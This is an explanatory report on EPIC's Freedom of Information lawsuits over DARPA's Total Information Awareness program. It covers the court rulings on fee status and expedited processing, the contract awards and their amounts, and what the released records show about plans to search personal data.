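# EPIC's Freedom of Information lawsuits and the records of Total Information Awareness

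## How EPIC requested the records and sued for them

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a US Defense Department research program that aimed to find terrorists by searching very large collections of data. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it through the Information Awareness Office (IAO), which was established in January 2002. Strictly, TIA was the system meant to tie the office's work together, but people also used the name more loosely to include separate research efforts. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* counts 16 of these. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, headed the office. A jury convicted him in 1990 over the Iran-Contra affair, but an appeals court reversed the convictions in 1991.

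In May 2003 DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. The Department of Defense (2003) explained in a report to Congress that the old name had "created in some minds the impression" that the system would build dossiers on US citizens. Congress closed the IAO that September. It also ended funding for most of TIA's components, the legal website FindLaw reported.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a nonprofit research and advocacy group in Washington that began work in 1994. Its tool against TIA was the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency has twenty working days to decide whether to comply. It may withhold material under nine exemptions, including those for classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberations. If the agency refuses or doesn't respond by the deadline, the requester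 can sue in a federal district court.

Fees depend on who makes the request. Commercial requesters pay for the search, the copying and the time officials spend reviewing documents. Schools, scientific institutions and "representatives of the news media" pay only for copies, and only after the first 100 pages. Everyone else pays for search and copying. Any requester can also ask for a waiver by arguing that disclosure serves the public, but requesters with news media status get their lower fees automatically, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explained in *'News media' FOI fee status awarded public interest group* (2003).

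### The first request

On February 21, 2002, EPIC asked the Defense Department for all its records on the IAO, Poindexter and Syntek Corporation. Syntek was Poindexter's former employer and had helped develop Project Genoa, one of the search tools TIA was to use, according to EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*. The IAO was then about a month old. DARPA did not publish its call for TIA research proposals (BAA-02-08) until March 21, and the *New York Times* article that made the program widely known appeared in November.

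EPIC asked for news media status in the same letter, citing its biweekly electronic newsletter, its reports and its online library. The dispute over this status lasted almost eleven months. Judge John Bates, of the federal district court in Washington, later recounted the exchange of letters in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Defense* (2003).

The department refused EPIC news-media status on March 1. Its regulations reserved that status for people who gather news for an entity "organized and operated to publish or broadcast news to the public", and the official who replied strongly doubted that most of the documents would count as news. He put EPIC in the "other" category and said that nobody would start searching until EPIC agreed to pay.

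EPIC appealed on March 12 and enclosed fifty pages from its website. It wrote that its newsletter went to more than 15,000 readers, many of whom covered technology for major news outlets. The department denied the appeal on April 16, distinguishing an organization that disseminates information, as EPIC had described itself, from one that exists in order to disseminate it. EPIC asked for reconsideration on May 10. On May 28 the same official answered that EPIC's website described a "public interest research center" founded to draw attention to civil liberties issues, and that this was evidently its main statement of purpose. He told EPIC that it could go to court, and EPIC sued.

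### The fee ruling

The case, No. 02-1233, came before Bates as a motion for a preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed that he should decide the merits at the same time. Bates ruled for EPIC on January 16, 2003 (241 F. Supp. 2d 5). The only issue was the fee category, so he did not consider whether any particular record was secret or exempt for some other reason.

The parties first disputed how much weight the court owed the Pentagon's view. The Pentagon asked for the deferential standard, under which a judge overturns an agency's decision only if it is arbitrary. EPIC wanted the court to consider the question afresh. Bates thought the statute, its history and most earlier rulings supported EPIC's position on the standard, but he did not decide which standard applied because EPIC won under either.

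EPIC won because of a 1989 precedent, *National Security Archive v. Department of Defense*. The Archive, a research institute that collects government documents on foreign and defense policy, had sued the same department over the same fee status, and the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled in its favor. Under that court's test, a representative of the news media collects information that some part of the public may want, uses editorial skill to turn it into "a distinct work," and gets that work to readers or viewers.

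The appeals court had been stricter than this summary suggests. It held that most of the Archive's work, such as keeping documents where researchers could consult them, did not qualify it, because making information available is different from publishing it. The Archive, which had published one book at the time, qualified only because it planned to publish sets of documents on subjects like nuclear weapons policy.

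EPIC had published seven books, including an international survey of privacy law and another of encryption policy. It drew their contents from court records, government agencies, law reviews, other news sources and its own FOIA requests. Judge Bates found that this went far beyond the publishing plan that had qualified the National Security Archive for news media status in 1989, and he saw no material difference between the two groups.

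The comparison also refuted the Pentagon's main arguments. The department had objected that EPIC was a public interest research center and that it was tax-exempt, but both were also true of the Archive. Bates held that a group's status depends on what it does, regardless of its corporate form or what it calls itself.

The newsletter was his second, independent ground. The department's regulation named "publishers of periodicals" as an example of news media, provided that they carry news and offer their product to the general public. That wording came from the White House budget office, which had replaced "newspaper" and "magazine" with "periodical" in its 1987 fee guidelines so that agencies would not exclude newsletters. EPIC had published its newsletter every two weeks for eight years, anyone could subscribe for free, and its articles covered court cases, bills and government policy. Delivery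 by email made no difference, since the regulation also covered electronic media.

Bates also noted that four other federal agencies already treated EPIC as news media, a fact the Pentagon had not tried to explain. Two of them, the National Security Agency and the Defense Technical Information Center, had applied the regulation at issue, and the NSA had done so thirteen days before EPIC sent its request.

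The Pentagon still had reason to worry about how far such a rule would reach, because many lobbying groups issue reports and mailings. Bates addressed this in two footnotes. He wrote that a newsletter must appear regularly over a period of time and carry actual news, so one devoted to promoting its own publisher would not qualify. He also doubted that a website alone would be enough, because virtually every business, law firm and trade association in Washington had one and they could not all be news media. This doubt fits the 1989 distinction between publishing a work and leaving material where people can find it, although Bates did not put it that way. It did not affect EPIC, which also had the books and the newsletter.

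Congress settled the definition in the OPEN Government Act of 2007, which wrote the three-part test of 1989 into FOIA almost word for word and added free distribution to the ways a periodical may reach the public. The appeals court in Washington interpreted the new text in *Cause of Action v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). It held that the status depends more on the nature of the requester than on the particular request, and that an advocacy group can qualify if it meets all three parts of the test. The law now matches Bates's ruling on the central point, though Congress took its language from the 1989 case, which Bates had also relied on.

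### What the ruling did and did not order

Bates ordered the department to classify EPIC as news media for its request of February 21, 2002, and to process that request "expeditiously". He set no deadline and did not order the release of any document. The release resulted from talks EPIC then held with DARPA to simplify the processing, according to EPIC's analysis of the contractor documents (2003). The first records appeared on February 27, six weeks after the ruling.

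In the same analysis, EPIC wrote that the department had "attempted to block the public release" of the papers with "unprecedented fees". This is an advocate's description and should be treated with some caution. The "other" category is ordinary, and Bates mentioned no sum that the Pentagon had demanded. But the Pentagon's refusal to search until EPIC promised to pay did hold up the request for most of a year.

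Partly because the fee dispute delayed the search, EPIC's request brought the best-known records of TIA to the public, even though DARPA wrote them after EPIC made the request. These are the papers of February 2003, DARPA's letters to companies that had answered its call for proposals. DARPA issued the call four weeks after EPIC's request, and the latest letter is dated December 4, 2002. If the Pentagon had granted the fee status on March 1, 2002 and searched that week, it would have found none of these letters.

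### The second request

By the time EPIC asked again, TIA was national news. EPIC's *Previous Top News 2002* (2002), a collection of dated notices from its website, shows how quickly this happened. EPIC noted the *Times* report on November 11. Four days later it posted a description of the TIA system but didn't explain how it had obtained the document, so there is no basis here for counting it among the records the lawsuits produced. On November 18 more than thirty civil liberties groups called on the Senate to stop the program.

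EPIC's second request followed on November 21 and sought the program's legal and privacy records. A new suit followed within four weeks, and by December 19 the Pentagon had released one document, a study with the title "Security with Privacy". EPIC headed its notice "Pentagon Makes Incomplete Response". (In a notice of August 2003 it reversed the title to "Privacy with Security", which can give the impression of two studies.)

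The date of the suit is uncertain. EPIC's newsletter of December 12, 2002, still described its TIA requests as pending, which would place the new suit in the following week. But the newsletter is weak evidence, because it also omitted No. 02-1233, which was certainly in court by then.

EPIC sued before the ordinary deadline of December 20, which was twenty working days from November 21. The most likely explanation is that it had asked for expedited processing, which moves urgent requests ahead of the queue. The department must decide whether to expedite a request within ten calendar days. EPIC gave no docket number when it announced the study, and it is unclear how the suit ended.

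### The releases

The dates below are those of EPIC's notices. The later dates come from EPIC's *Previous Top News 2003* (2003) and *Previous Top News 2004* (2004).

| Date | Records | Where they came from, by EPIC's account |
|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2002 | One study, "Security with Privacy" | A suit over TIA records, no number given |
| February 27, 2003 | 180 pages of letters to companies that had sought TIA funding | No. 02-1233 |
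| April 4, 2003 | Statements of work, with deliverables and timelines | "An EPIC lawsuit", no number given |
| February 5, 2004 | Internal DARPA email about the data broker Acxiom | FOIA, no suit named |

The April papers probably belong to No. 02-1233 too, since EPIC had said in February that it expected more from that case over the next few months. The Acxiom email is harder to match to a request. EPIC did not say which request produced it, or which produced one further set of papers, posted on September 13, 2004. That set recorded meetings in May and June 2002 between Poindexter and Wesley Clark, a retired general who was lobbying for Acxiom. EPIC also reported how much it received but not how much the Pentagon withheld, so the share of the files that was released is unknown.

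### The Defense Intelligence Agency case

After TIA lost its funding, EPIC tried the same method on another Pentagon project. On May 21, 2004, it asked the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for records on Verity K2 Enterprise, a program the agency reportedly used to search intelligence files and the internet for signs of terrorism. EPIC requested expedited processing. To show urgency, it cited a new report by the Pentagon's Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, which had called for "rapid action" on government data mining, and two *New York Times* articles about the report.

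The agency did not reply in time, and EPIC sued on July 20. The agency refused the request on August 13. Government Executive's *Defense Department, privacy group spar over data request* (2004) reverses this order and presents the suit as a response to the refusal. The December 8 ruling in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Defense*, Kollar-Kotelly (2004), gives the correct order. This case is separate from the one over fees, which has the same name.

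FOIA grants expedited processing only for a "compelling need". This means either a threat to someone's life or safety, or an urgency to inform the public about government activity, shown by a requester whose main activity is disseminating information. The Pentagon did not dispute that EPIC was such a requester. Two years earlier, it had insisted that EPIC was not organized to publish news. Although the two legal categories differ, the concession shows that the Pentagon's position had shifted considerably.

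EPIC lost on the remaining issue, urgency. Under the department's regulation, the information must have a value "that will be lost if not disseminated quickly", which ordinarily means a breaking news story. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that EPIC had shown public interest in data mining generally but not in Verity K2 Enterprise, which neither the committee's report nor the two articles mentioned. A congressional audit had counted 199 data mining efforts across the government, 40 of them in the Defense Department. If interest in the general subject were enough, a request about any of the 199 could receive expedited processing. She quoted the appeals court's warning that "prioritizing all requests would effectively prioritize none."

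She also counted the lack of press coverage against EPIC. The DIA's use of the software had been public knowledge since at least December 2002, and the *Times* and Reuters, both Verity customers, had published nothing about the software's use for data mining. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press observed in *Court rejects expedited review request, citing lack of media interest* (2004) that this reasoning judges public interest by the interest the media have already shown rather than by what affects the public's welfare.

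The criticism has force, because a requester who hopes to expose an unknown program will seldom have press clippings about it. EPIC's February 2002 letter on the IAO would have failed this test just as the Verity request did. By November 2002, when newspapers were running editorials about TIA, a request for faster processing would have been easy to support. The judge's answer is that moving one request forward pushes somebody else's back. This is true, but it means that the fast procedure works best for subjects that reporters have already found.

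The ruling settled how quickly the request would be handled, but the request itself was still pending. At a hearing the same month, Government Executive reported, the Pentagon's lawyer described the material as "more inches of documents than feet" and said the department would need at least four months. EPIC's general counsel, David Sobel, called that extremely generous and asked for releases in installments. Kollar-Kotelly gave the department until December 28 to propose a schedule or ask for a delay. She also urged it to say by then when it could supply a Vaughn index, a list of the records an agency means to withhold.

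## What the contract records show about projects, companies and money

Nearly all the contract papers EPIC obtained come from one competition for research funding, which DARPA opened on March 21, 2002 with a "broad agency announcement", BAA-02-08. This type of public notice describes a problem and invites anyone to propose research on it. DARPA wanted information technology to help find foreign terrorists, track them and work out their intentions. EPIC noted in its analysis of the papers that DARPA excluded research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements" to existing practice.

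According to Route Fifty's *Grants under way for TIA*, DARPA's call offered only "a total of several million dollars," and DARPA asked proposers to divide their work into parts costing $200,000 to $1 million a year each. It planned for five years of work. The first three would produce limited demonstrations and early prototypes, and the last two would extend the most promising of them into a larger system.

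### Three topic areas and six older programs

Proposers could work in any of three topic areas. The first was very large repositories of information from many sources, together with technology to protect privacy. The second was tools that teams of analysts would use to model threats, generate scenarios, assess risks and prepare responses. The third was a working prototype that would combine the results of the other two areas with research DARPA was already funding. DARPA wanted intelligence agencies to be able to try out and adopt the results, which were to be "usable tools, rather than demonstrations".

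The call named six existing programs for the prototype to draw on. The Congressional Research Service described their aims:

- Genoa was to help analysts in different organizations reason together and compare possible outcomes. It first received money in 1996, and its successor, Genoa II, in fiscal 2003.
- EELD (Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery) was to find links among people, organizations, places and things in intelligence messages and law enforcement records.
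- WAE (Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment) was to predict how terrorists would behave and how they would react to US actions.
- TIDES (Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization) was to find, summarize and translate important material in foreign languages.
- Human ID at a Distance was to recognize individuals from sensor data, for instance by their face or walk.
- Bio-Surveillance was to detect a secret biological attack from data on human, animal and crop health.

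The name "Total Information Awareness" was older than the program. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit investigative group, found a May 1999 DARPA notice about buying engineering support for "Project Genoa and Total Information Awareness".

The older programs had their own contractors. DARPA's list of its fiscal 2002 contracts (DARPA, 2003) shows that IAO funded Georgia Tech for Human ID, the University of Massachusetts for EELD and the company Veridian for Bio-Surveillance, all under agreements made before the call. The Center for Public Integrity counted at least 24 universities that had received almost $10 million in five years for related research. EPIC's papers therefore identify the winners of one competition, but many others worked on parts of TIA.

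### How to read the papers

The letters told companies whether DARPA had accepted their proposals. There are 26 approvals and 154 rejections. In a typical rejection, Poindexter gave the proposal's title and control number, wrote that DARPA had evaluated it by the criteria in the call for proposals, and expressed regret without giving reasons for the decision.

The titles of rejected proposals are evidence of what companies hoped to sell, but they don't show what DARPA planned to build. One company offered a "Terrorist Surveillance System Prototype", and another, in Anchorage, offered an internet course in creative thinking. DARPA turned both down.

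EPIC inferred that the first digit of each control number stands for the topic area, so that 1.01 is a repository project and 3.09 a prototype project. The title of a rejected proposal, 3.11, supports this because it includes "Technical Topic Area III: Prototype System Technologies". If so, DARPA approved 3 repository projects, 17 projects on tools for analysts and 6 on the prototype. Most of the approvals went to tools for analysts, although EPIC called the prototype the most significant focus of the program, which may be true of the program's purpose.

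Route Fifty's *DARPA awards TIA grants for research* (2003) lists 23 winners, which is consistent with a count of 26 awards because Alphatech, Hicks & Associates and the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) each won twice.

For most approved projects, the letters also name a government contact. Eight contacts are at the Air Force Research Laboratory, seven at SPAWAR, the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command, and seven at DARPA. EPIC took these names as a sign of who might use or develop the technology, and asked why the Air Force and Navy were funding "domestic surveillance infrastructure". But DARPA regularly has the armed services handle its contracts. DARPA's *FY 2003 Contracts*, a list of the money it committed that year, names such an agent for many projects, including research on batteries, lasers and microchips. A contact at an Air Force laboratory is therefore weak evidence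 that the Air Force wanted to use the product. The laboratory did have a closer connection to TIA through Douglas Dyer, who wrote the call and had developed parts of the technology there before he moved to DARPA.

Award forms and statements of work show what happened after approval. An award form gives a contract's date and amount, and a statement of work lists what the contractor must deliver and when. EPIC's table of all 26 projects, *Approved Contractors for BAA-02-08*, combines these records with the letters.

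The government had already published some of the amounts in online contract notices, so some of EPIC's figures can be checked. The notice for Veridian, reprinted as SAM Daily's *Human Augmentation of Reasoning Through Patterning (HARP)* (2003), has the same date and amount as EPIC's record, $27,384,578. The amount for Global Infotek in SAM Daily's *Information Awareness* (2002) also matches to the dollar. So does the amount for Evolving Logic in another SAM Daily notice of the same title, though its date is a day later than EPIC's. None of these notices mentions TIA by name, but Poindexter's letters connect the contracts to it.

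Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) is the exception. EPIC recorded $4,643,609 for SAIC's contract of February 5, 2003, while SAM Daily's *DARPA GENOA II* (2003) lists a $7,285,965 award to the company on the same day. The notice covers nine contract lines, so its amount may include optional work that EPIC's figure leaves out.

### What the contractors were to build

Veridian had the largest award in EPIC's table. A 2003 news story, which Fox News (2015) carries under a later date, describes its project from the contract records. Veridian was to write software that would let analysts and decision makers quickly build scenarios together and play out warnings and responses. The project belongs with the tools for analysts, and nothing in this description involves searching personal records.

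Fox News also describes a $1.7 million project at the University of Southern California, "Just-In-Case Just-In-Time Analysis", which was to produce software that let analysts quickly assess data from many sources together. Cycorp, a Texas company, won $9,893,161 for a "Terrorism Knowledge Base". A knowledge base stores facts and rules in a form that software can use to draw conclusions. Cycorp already worked on this kind of technology for DARPA. In fiscal 2002 it received $3.0 million from another program, Rapid Knowledge Formation, and $234,000 from the IAO.

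Hicks & Associates, of McLean, Virginia, held the main prototype contract, "Information Awareness Prototype System Development", worth up to $19.3 million. According to Fox News, the company would design tests for TIA tools over several years and help DARPA evaluate software that other contractors had written. It would also prepare fake databases for experiments before any agents received the software. This work is narrower than building the whole system, which the contract's title suggests. A second Hicks contract, for $897,706, covered "red teaming", in which people play the enemy to test a system.

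Three of the 17 approvals for analysts' tools were for projects that had little to do with TIA's purpose. Lockheed Martin was to work on simulations for "Battle Reconstruction", the Canadian company Oculus on three-dimensional battlefield displays, and the Analysis Group on "Project Anaconda", which shares its name with an American battle in Afghanistan that March. DARPA's Information Exploitation Office paid for all three. They appear in the records because they were proposed under the same call as the others.

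### What the awards add up to

EPIC's table lists amounts for 14 of the 26 projects, totaling $94,075,961. EPIC also found a $4,774,046 award to Alphatech, dated November 21, 2002, but could not tell which of the company's two projects it was for. Including it brings the total to $98,850,007. Veridian and Hicks together account for $47,582,284, or 48 percent of that total.

Alphatech's November award was most likely for Polestar, its tool for explaining policies through stories and arguments, rather than for its repository project. DARPA's list has two new Alphatech contracts, one labeled Genoa II and the other Genisys, a database program that began in fiscal 2003. The numbering suggests that the November award was the Genoa II contract, because its number, F30602-03-C-0005, falls among those of the other Air Force awards from late 2002, while the Genisys contract is number 24 in the same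 series.

If so, tools for analysts account for about $70.0 million of the total, the prototype for $28.8 million and data repositories for nothing, because the papers have gaps. One of the three repository projects was PARC's "Protecting Privacy of Individuals in Terrorist Tracking Applications", which was to hide people's names from analysts until someone authorized their release. EPIC had no amount for it, but InternetNews' *DARPA Funds TIA Privacy Study* reported a contract of $3.5 million over 42 months, which raises the total to about $102.4 million. DARPA also committed $3,024,500 to Alphatech's Genisys contract in fiscal 2003, which probably paid for a second repository project.

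Amounts are missing for all seven projects with a contact at DARPA itself, including the three that the Information Exploitation Office paid for. EPIC's total mostly reflects contracts that the Air Force and Navy handled. An approval letter does not prove that a contract followed, so some of the missing amounts could be zero.

### Awards are not spending

The totals are also too high as a measure of spending, because many of the amounts are ceilings. Fox News gives Veridian's and Hicks's as "up to" figures, and the Hicks contract included options that DARPA could take up depending on how much work it needed. The table uses DARPA's 2003 list to compare the six awards that the Air Force laboratory handled with the money the agency had obligated, meaning legally committed, in that fiscal year. It assumes that the Alphatech award is the Genoa II contract.

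| Contractor | Award in EPIC's table | Genoa II money obligated, fiscal 2003 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veridian | $27,384,578 | $3,177,000 | 12% |
| Cycorp | $9,893,161 | $1,315,200 | 13% |
| Telcordia | $5,233,690 | $383,993 | 7% |
| Alphatech | $4,774,046 | $719,040 | 15% |
| ISX | $4,639,832 | $796,800 | 17% |
| 21st Century Technologies | $1,410,046 | $191,040 | 14% |
| Total | $53,335,353 | $6,583,073 | 12% |

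A low share is normal in the first year of a multiyear contract, and DARPA may have paid more later. But Congress ended most of TIA's funding as that fiscal year closed, so the companies may not have received the rest. The award forms don't support reports that TIA "spent" nearly $100 million on these contracts.

The 2003 list puts these contracts under DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office, along with EELD and Bio-Surveillance, which the 2002 list had put under the IAO. Searching the 2003 list for "IAO" will therefore miss most of that office's research. DARPA printed the 2003 list in 2012, long after the IAO had closed.

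In February 2003, before it had the award forms, EPIC relied on the terms of the call for proposals and underestimated the awards. It wrote that applicants should expect $200,000 to $1 million a year for most proposals. Even at $1 million a year, Veridian's award would have taken more than 27 years to pay out. The call's wording, as quoted by Route Fifty, seems to apply the range to each part of a project, and a large project could have many parts.

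### Other totals in circulation

In December 2002, two months before EPIC received its first letters, the Center for Public Integrity reported that eight companies working on TIA had won DARPA contracts worth $88 million since 1997. This is close to EPIC's total, but it includes all the DARPA contracts the Center found for those companies, whatever their subject, and most of them predated TIA. Only two of the eight companies, Booz Allen Hamilton and Lockheed Martin, also appear among the 26 approvals. The two totals overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them together would be wrong.

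The Center also reported that Booz Allen had won a TIA contract that would be worth $62 million over five years if DARPA took up every option. EPIC's table lists $8,626,727 for the company's project, "Assured Transition and Transformation". These could be two contracts, or one contract with and without its options, and neither source gives a contract number to settle this. If the $62 million contract was part of the same competition, Booz Allen had the largest award, not Veridian.

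The budget figures also differ because they cover different sets of work. Pete Aldridge, the under secretary of defense responsible for the program, told reporters that TIA would cost $10 million in fiscal 2003, while others cited more than $100 million. The Congressional Research Service explained that the $10 million was for joining the parts into one system. DARPA had requested $110.6 million for this work and the programs it expected to join, and $137.5 million for everything the IAO managed. The office's total for fiscal 2001 to 2003 was $317.0 million. By March 2003, DARPA had obligated $7.4 million of the $10 million.

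The $10 million figure is compatible with the much larger awards because the awards cover several years and DARPA charged much of the work on analysts' tools to Genoa II, which had its own budget. DARPA had requested $7.0 million for Genoa and Genoa II in fiscal 2003, and the six contracts in the table received $6.6 million of Genoa II money that year. Aldridge's number was accurate for the integration work but did not include most of the research that made TIA possible.

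The budget for TIA programs grew by 70 percent from fiscal 2001 to fiscal 2003 when the same programs are counted in both years. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that spending would nearly triple, from $43 million to $110 million, but the Congressional Research Service puts the 2001 figure at $65.0 million. The difference between the 2001 figures is almost exactly the $21.5 million for TIDES and related translation work. The Center seems to have left this work out for 2001 and included it for 2003.

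### The Syntek contract

Below its table, EPIC listed a contract with Poindexter's former employer, Syntek. A Navy training systems office signed it on September 20, 2002, eight months after Poindexter took over the IAO. The contract was worth $5,021,451 and covered what EPIC called "unspecified work". It has no control number from the competition and is not in the totals above.

The amount is striking compared with Syntek's earlier DARPA contracts. The Center for Public Integrity found nine since 1997, worth $1.18 million in total. Poindexter had joined Syntek in 1996, worked on Genoa there through 2001 and reported pay of $147,182 a year. But the new contract does not show that the money was for TIA or that Poindexter had any part in the award. The Navy signed the contract, but that doesn't rule out a link, since DARPA often placed contracts through the Navy.

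DARPA's instructions to proposers are better evidence of a continuing relationship. According to the Center, they listed Syntek among five companies whose staff would help administer the evaluation of proposals and advise on technical subjects. Poindexter's former employer thus had a role in the competition whose results he signed, though the instructions do not show that its staff scored proposals or chose winners. A statement of work for the Navy contract, or a record of who funded it, would show whether it had anything to do with TIA.

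## What the records show about plans for personal data

The contract papers mostly describe software for analysts and give little sign of whose records it would search. The evidence on that comes from five other sources: a passage in DARPA's call for proposals, a description of the TIA system, a study of privacy technology, an email about the data broker Acxiom, and a proposal Acxiom made to the Justice Department. EPIC obtained the study, the email and the proposal through FOIA. DARPA had published the call for proposals, and EPIC probably got the system description some other way.

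### The "grand database"

EPIC quoted a passage on data repositories from BAA-02-08, the call of March 21, 2002. In it, Douglas Dyer wrote that the national security community needed very large databases with "comprehensive information about all potential terrorist threats", including people who were planning or supporting attacks. Existing databases would be among the sources, and DARPA wanted technology for treating them as "a virtual, centralized, grand database", the phrase that critics quoted most readily.

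"Virtual" here means that the system sends one question to many databases and gathers the answers, so nobody has to copy all the records into one place. In a longer extract reproduced by the Doug Engelbart Institute, Dyer explained that this would require software to work out how each database was organized, deal with its access controls and translate a complex English question into a form the database could process. Poindexter described the same goal in a 2002 speech published by the Federation of American Scientists.

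The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) confirms this design. Alphatech, with Oracle as its subcontractor, was to link existing databases in the Genisys program without creating a new "megadatabase". The department denied that TIA involved a grand database of all US transactions, and suggested people may have misinterpreted DARPA's early presentations. But DARPA itself used the phrase "grand database" in a formal call for proposals, which also asked for technology to "populate" a database and mentioned an "Information Awareness database" that other DARPA tools would feed. The plan therefore seems to have been to search existing databases and also collect some new information about suspects.

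Linking databases also removes some of the protection that comes from keeping them apart. The department acknowledged that scattered records have a "practical obscurity" that TIA's search tools could eliminate, but argued that leaving the records with their owners was still safer than giving the government possession of them.

EPIC later wrote that the database would hold financial, medical, communication and travel records. The "grand database" passage doesn't list these types of records, but a graphic on DARPA's TIA website did. EPIC showed the graphic at a press briefing on November 25, 2002. Its categories also included education, housing and veterinary records. The graphic is good evidence that DARPA had these kinds of data in mind, but not that it had collected any.

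### The system description

The system description that EPIC posted on November 15, 2002, almost certainly did not come through FOIA, because EPIC said the study it received that December was the only document the Pentagon had provided.

*Total Information Awareness Program (TIA) System Description Document (SDD)*, version 1.1, dated July 19, 2002, sets out a software architecture in 150 pages. Mack, Bebee and colleagues (2002), who worked for Hicks & Associates and Booz Allen Hamilton, traced an analyst's work from gathering data and finding links, through comparing the results with models of threats, to reporting to a decision maker. For each step, they listed the available software and rated how ready it was.

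Much of the system did not exist yet. The records list the tools for data mining, combining data and matching people across aliases as still to be acquired or developed. The same was true of a "policy detector" meant to help analysts follow the rules on gathering data and "monitoring sources and individuals".

EPIC said the document described "an elaborate system of human identification and surveillance". The authors included face recognition, which they justified as protection for US forces and facilities. But only three of the 57 capabilities in their summary table concern identifying people, by face, expression or voice. They listed software only for faces. Many of the other capabilities involve processing text, building arguments and sharing results.

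The description states that TIA's experiments used "real data" but does not specify whose. It lists one experiment called Mistral, dated May 22, 2002, which involved analysts from the Army Intelligence and Security Command (INSCOM) and the US European Command. A second, Sirocco, was planned for August. The Pentagon told Congress that TIA began in fiscal 2003, which started in October 2002, but experiments under the TIA name were under way at least four months earlier.

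### "Security with Privacy"

EPIC wrote that this study recommended more Pentagon research on privacy, did not address policy and stated that it was "not a review of Total Information Awareness". *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (December 12, 2003), an audit by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, describes what is very probably the same study. The auditors called it the "Information, Security, and Technology 2002 Study" and wrote that DARPA had commissioned it, that it avoided policy, and that it neither criticized nor endorsed any DARPA program. Neither EPIC nor the auditors named the people who wrote it.

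By the auditors' account, the study concluded that technology could permit surveillance while limiting the exposure of individuals' information. It identified three safeguards:

- an automatic record of who had used a database
- a way to hide people's identities during searches of millions of records
- separation of databases, with access blocked for anyone who lacked authorization

The Department of Defense explained to Congress how DARPA hoped to build safeguards of this kind. In a program called Genisys Privacy Protection, PARC was to develop a "privacy appliance", hardware and software that would sit between the analyst and a database and remove identifying details before any analysis. For example, an analyst could search for someone who had bought both bomb materials and a plane ticket, and find out that there was a match without learning the person's name. The analyst would need further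 evidence and permission to see the name. The appliance would also log every use of the data in a record that nobody could alter, and an oversight authority would control it.

Removing names is not enough to keep people anonymous, because several harmless facts can together identify a person. PARC planned to track what analysts had already learned and stop giving them information at a set threshold unless an authority approved more. The department called this a difficult problem, since people can get facts from many sources and combine them in countless ways.

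These safeguards were still plans in May 2003. DARPA expected a working guard for US citizens' privacy in late fiscal 2004 and automated auditing in fiscal 2006. The study is evidence that DARPA was interested in privacy technology in 2002, but not of how well TIA protected privacy, a use the study expressly ruled out.

### The Acxiom email

Acxiom collects and sells personal information on a large scale. According to the German computing magazine Computerwoche, DARPA was interested in the company as a main source of data for TIA by the spring of 2002. The internal email that EPIC obtained in February 2004 is about using Acxiom in TIA experiments. Defense Tech's *ACXIOM & "TIA"* quotes its central passage, in which Dyer, then a lieutenant colonel, passed on advice from Jennifer Barrett, Acxiom's chief privacy officer.

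Barrett had told Dyer that people would object to "Big Brother, wide-coverage databases" but would accept the use of relevant data for specific purposes that everyone could agree on. Dyer wrote that this guidance had already shaped his thinking. He concluded that DARPA should start with the goal of tracking terrorists to prevent attacks and then identify the data it needed, rather than start by "getting all the data for any purpose". He thought DARPA's "templates and models of terrorists" were a good place to begin, but admitted that it could not define all of this in advance.

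Defense Tech fairly read this as advice on minimizing objections, since Barrett argued from what the public would tolerate, but it was also advice to use less data. DARPA's public account a year later described the same order of steps. Experts would imagine an attack, work out which purchases and trips it required, and search only for those patterns. The email can't show whether Barrett's advice led to that approach or matched what Dyer already intended.

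The email shows that the person who wrote the "grand database" passage was discussing commercial data on real people with a company that sold it. Neither the email nor the other records that EPIC released show a purchase.

### Acxiom's proposal to the Justice Department

Acxiom's other proposal was separate from TIA and predated DARPA's creation of the IAO. Acxiom wrote it with the computer science department of the University of Arkansas, and Computerwoche reports that Vic Snyder, a Democratic congressman from Arkansas, delivered it to the Justice Department in late 2001. EPIC requested the papers in 2004 and announced them as a "Massive Web Monitoring Plan" (EPIC 2006).

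Acxiom proposed software that would crawl the web, look for "marker words and phrases" and extract names, job titles, phone numbers and addresses. Once validated, the results would go into a database for official use. According to Computerwoche, the information could be used both for terrorism analysis and for identity checks by airlines, car rental agencies and other businesses. Acxiom and the university asked for $1 million over two years.

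Michael Chertoff, then an assistant attorney general, thanked the company in June 2002 and praised its "impressive technical capabilities". None of the released papers shows the department taking the idea further. EPIC (2005) had found in an earlier set of FOIA documents that Acxiom lobbied after September 11 for wider access to drivers' information and "credit headers" (the identifying details at the top of a credit report) for a similar verification system. These papers are evidence of what Acxiom wanted to sell and which laws it wanted changed, but not of what DARPA planned.

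### What DARPA considered

Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, called TIA "a Defense-funded project for domestic surveillance" in remarks carried by KDnuggets (2003). In November 2002 the Heritage Foundation's *No Orwellian Scheme Behind DARPA's Total Information Awareness System* had defended TIA as a potentially major help to intelligence agencies, if it worked and they deployed it under appropriate guidelines. The Defense Department said its researchers used only lawfully held intelligence and synthetic data, invented records made to resemble real ones. Both Rotenberg's statement and the department's could be true, since his was about the program's purpose and the department's was about its experiments.

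The department's report to Congress is the best evidence for EPIC's reading of TIA's purpose. In one part of TIA's testing, intelligence agencies tried out the network on the premise that the government already had the data it needed but had to share it better. In the other, researchers were testing whether adding "transaction data not already in government databases" would be "highly beneficial". Elsewhere, the report's examples of such transactions include plane tickets, payments for specialized training and phone calls.

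The department also discussed databases "in private hands" and warned that installing government software on them could raise a significant privacy concern. It promised that any use would comply with existing law. That promise was weaker than it may sound because, as the department observed, "few, if any, statutes flatly prohibit government access to information"; most set procedures for getting it.

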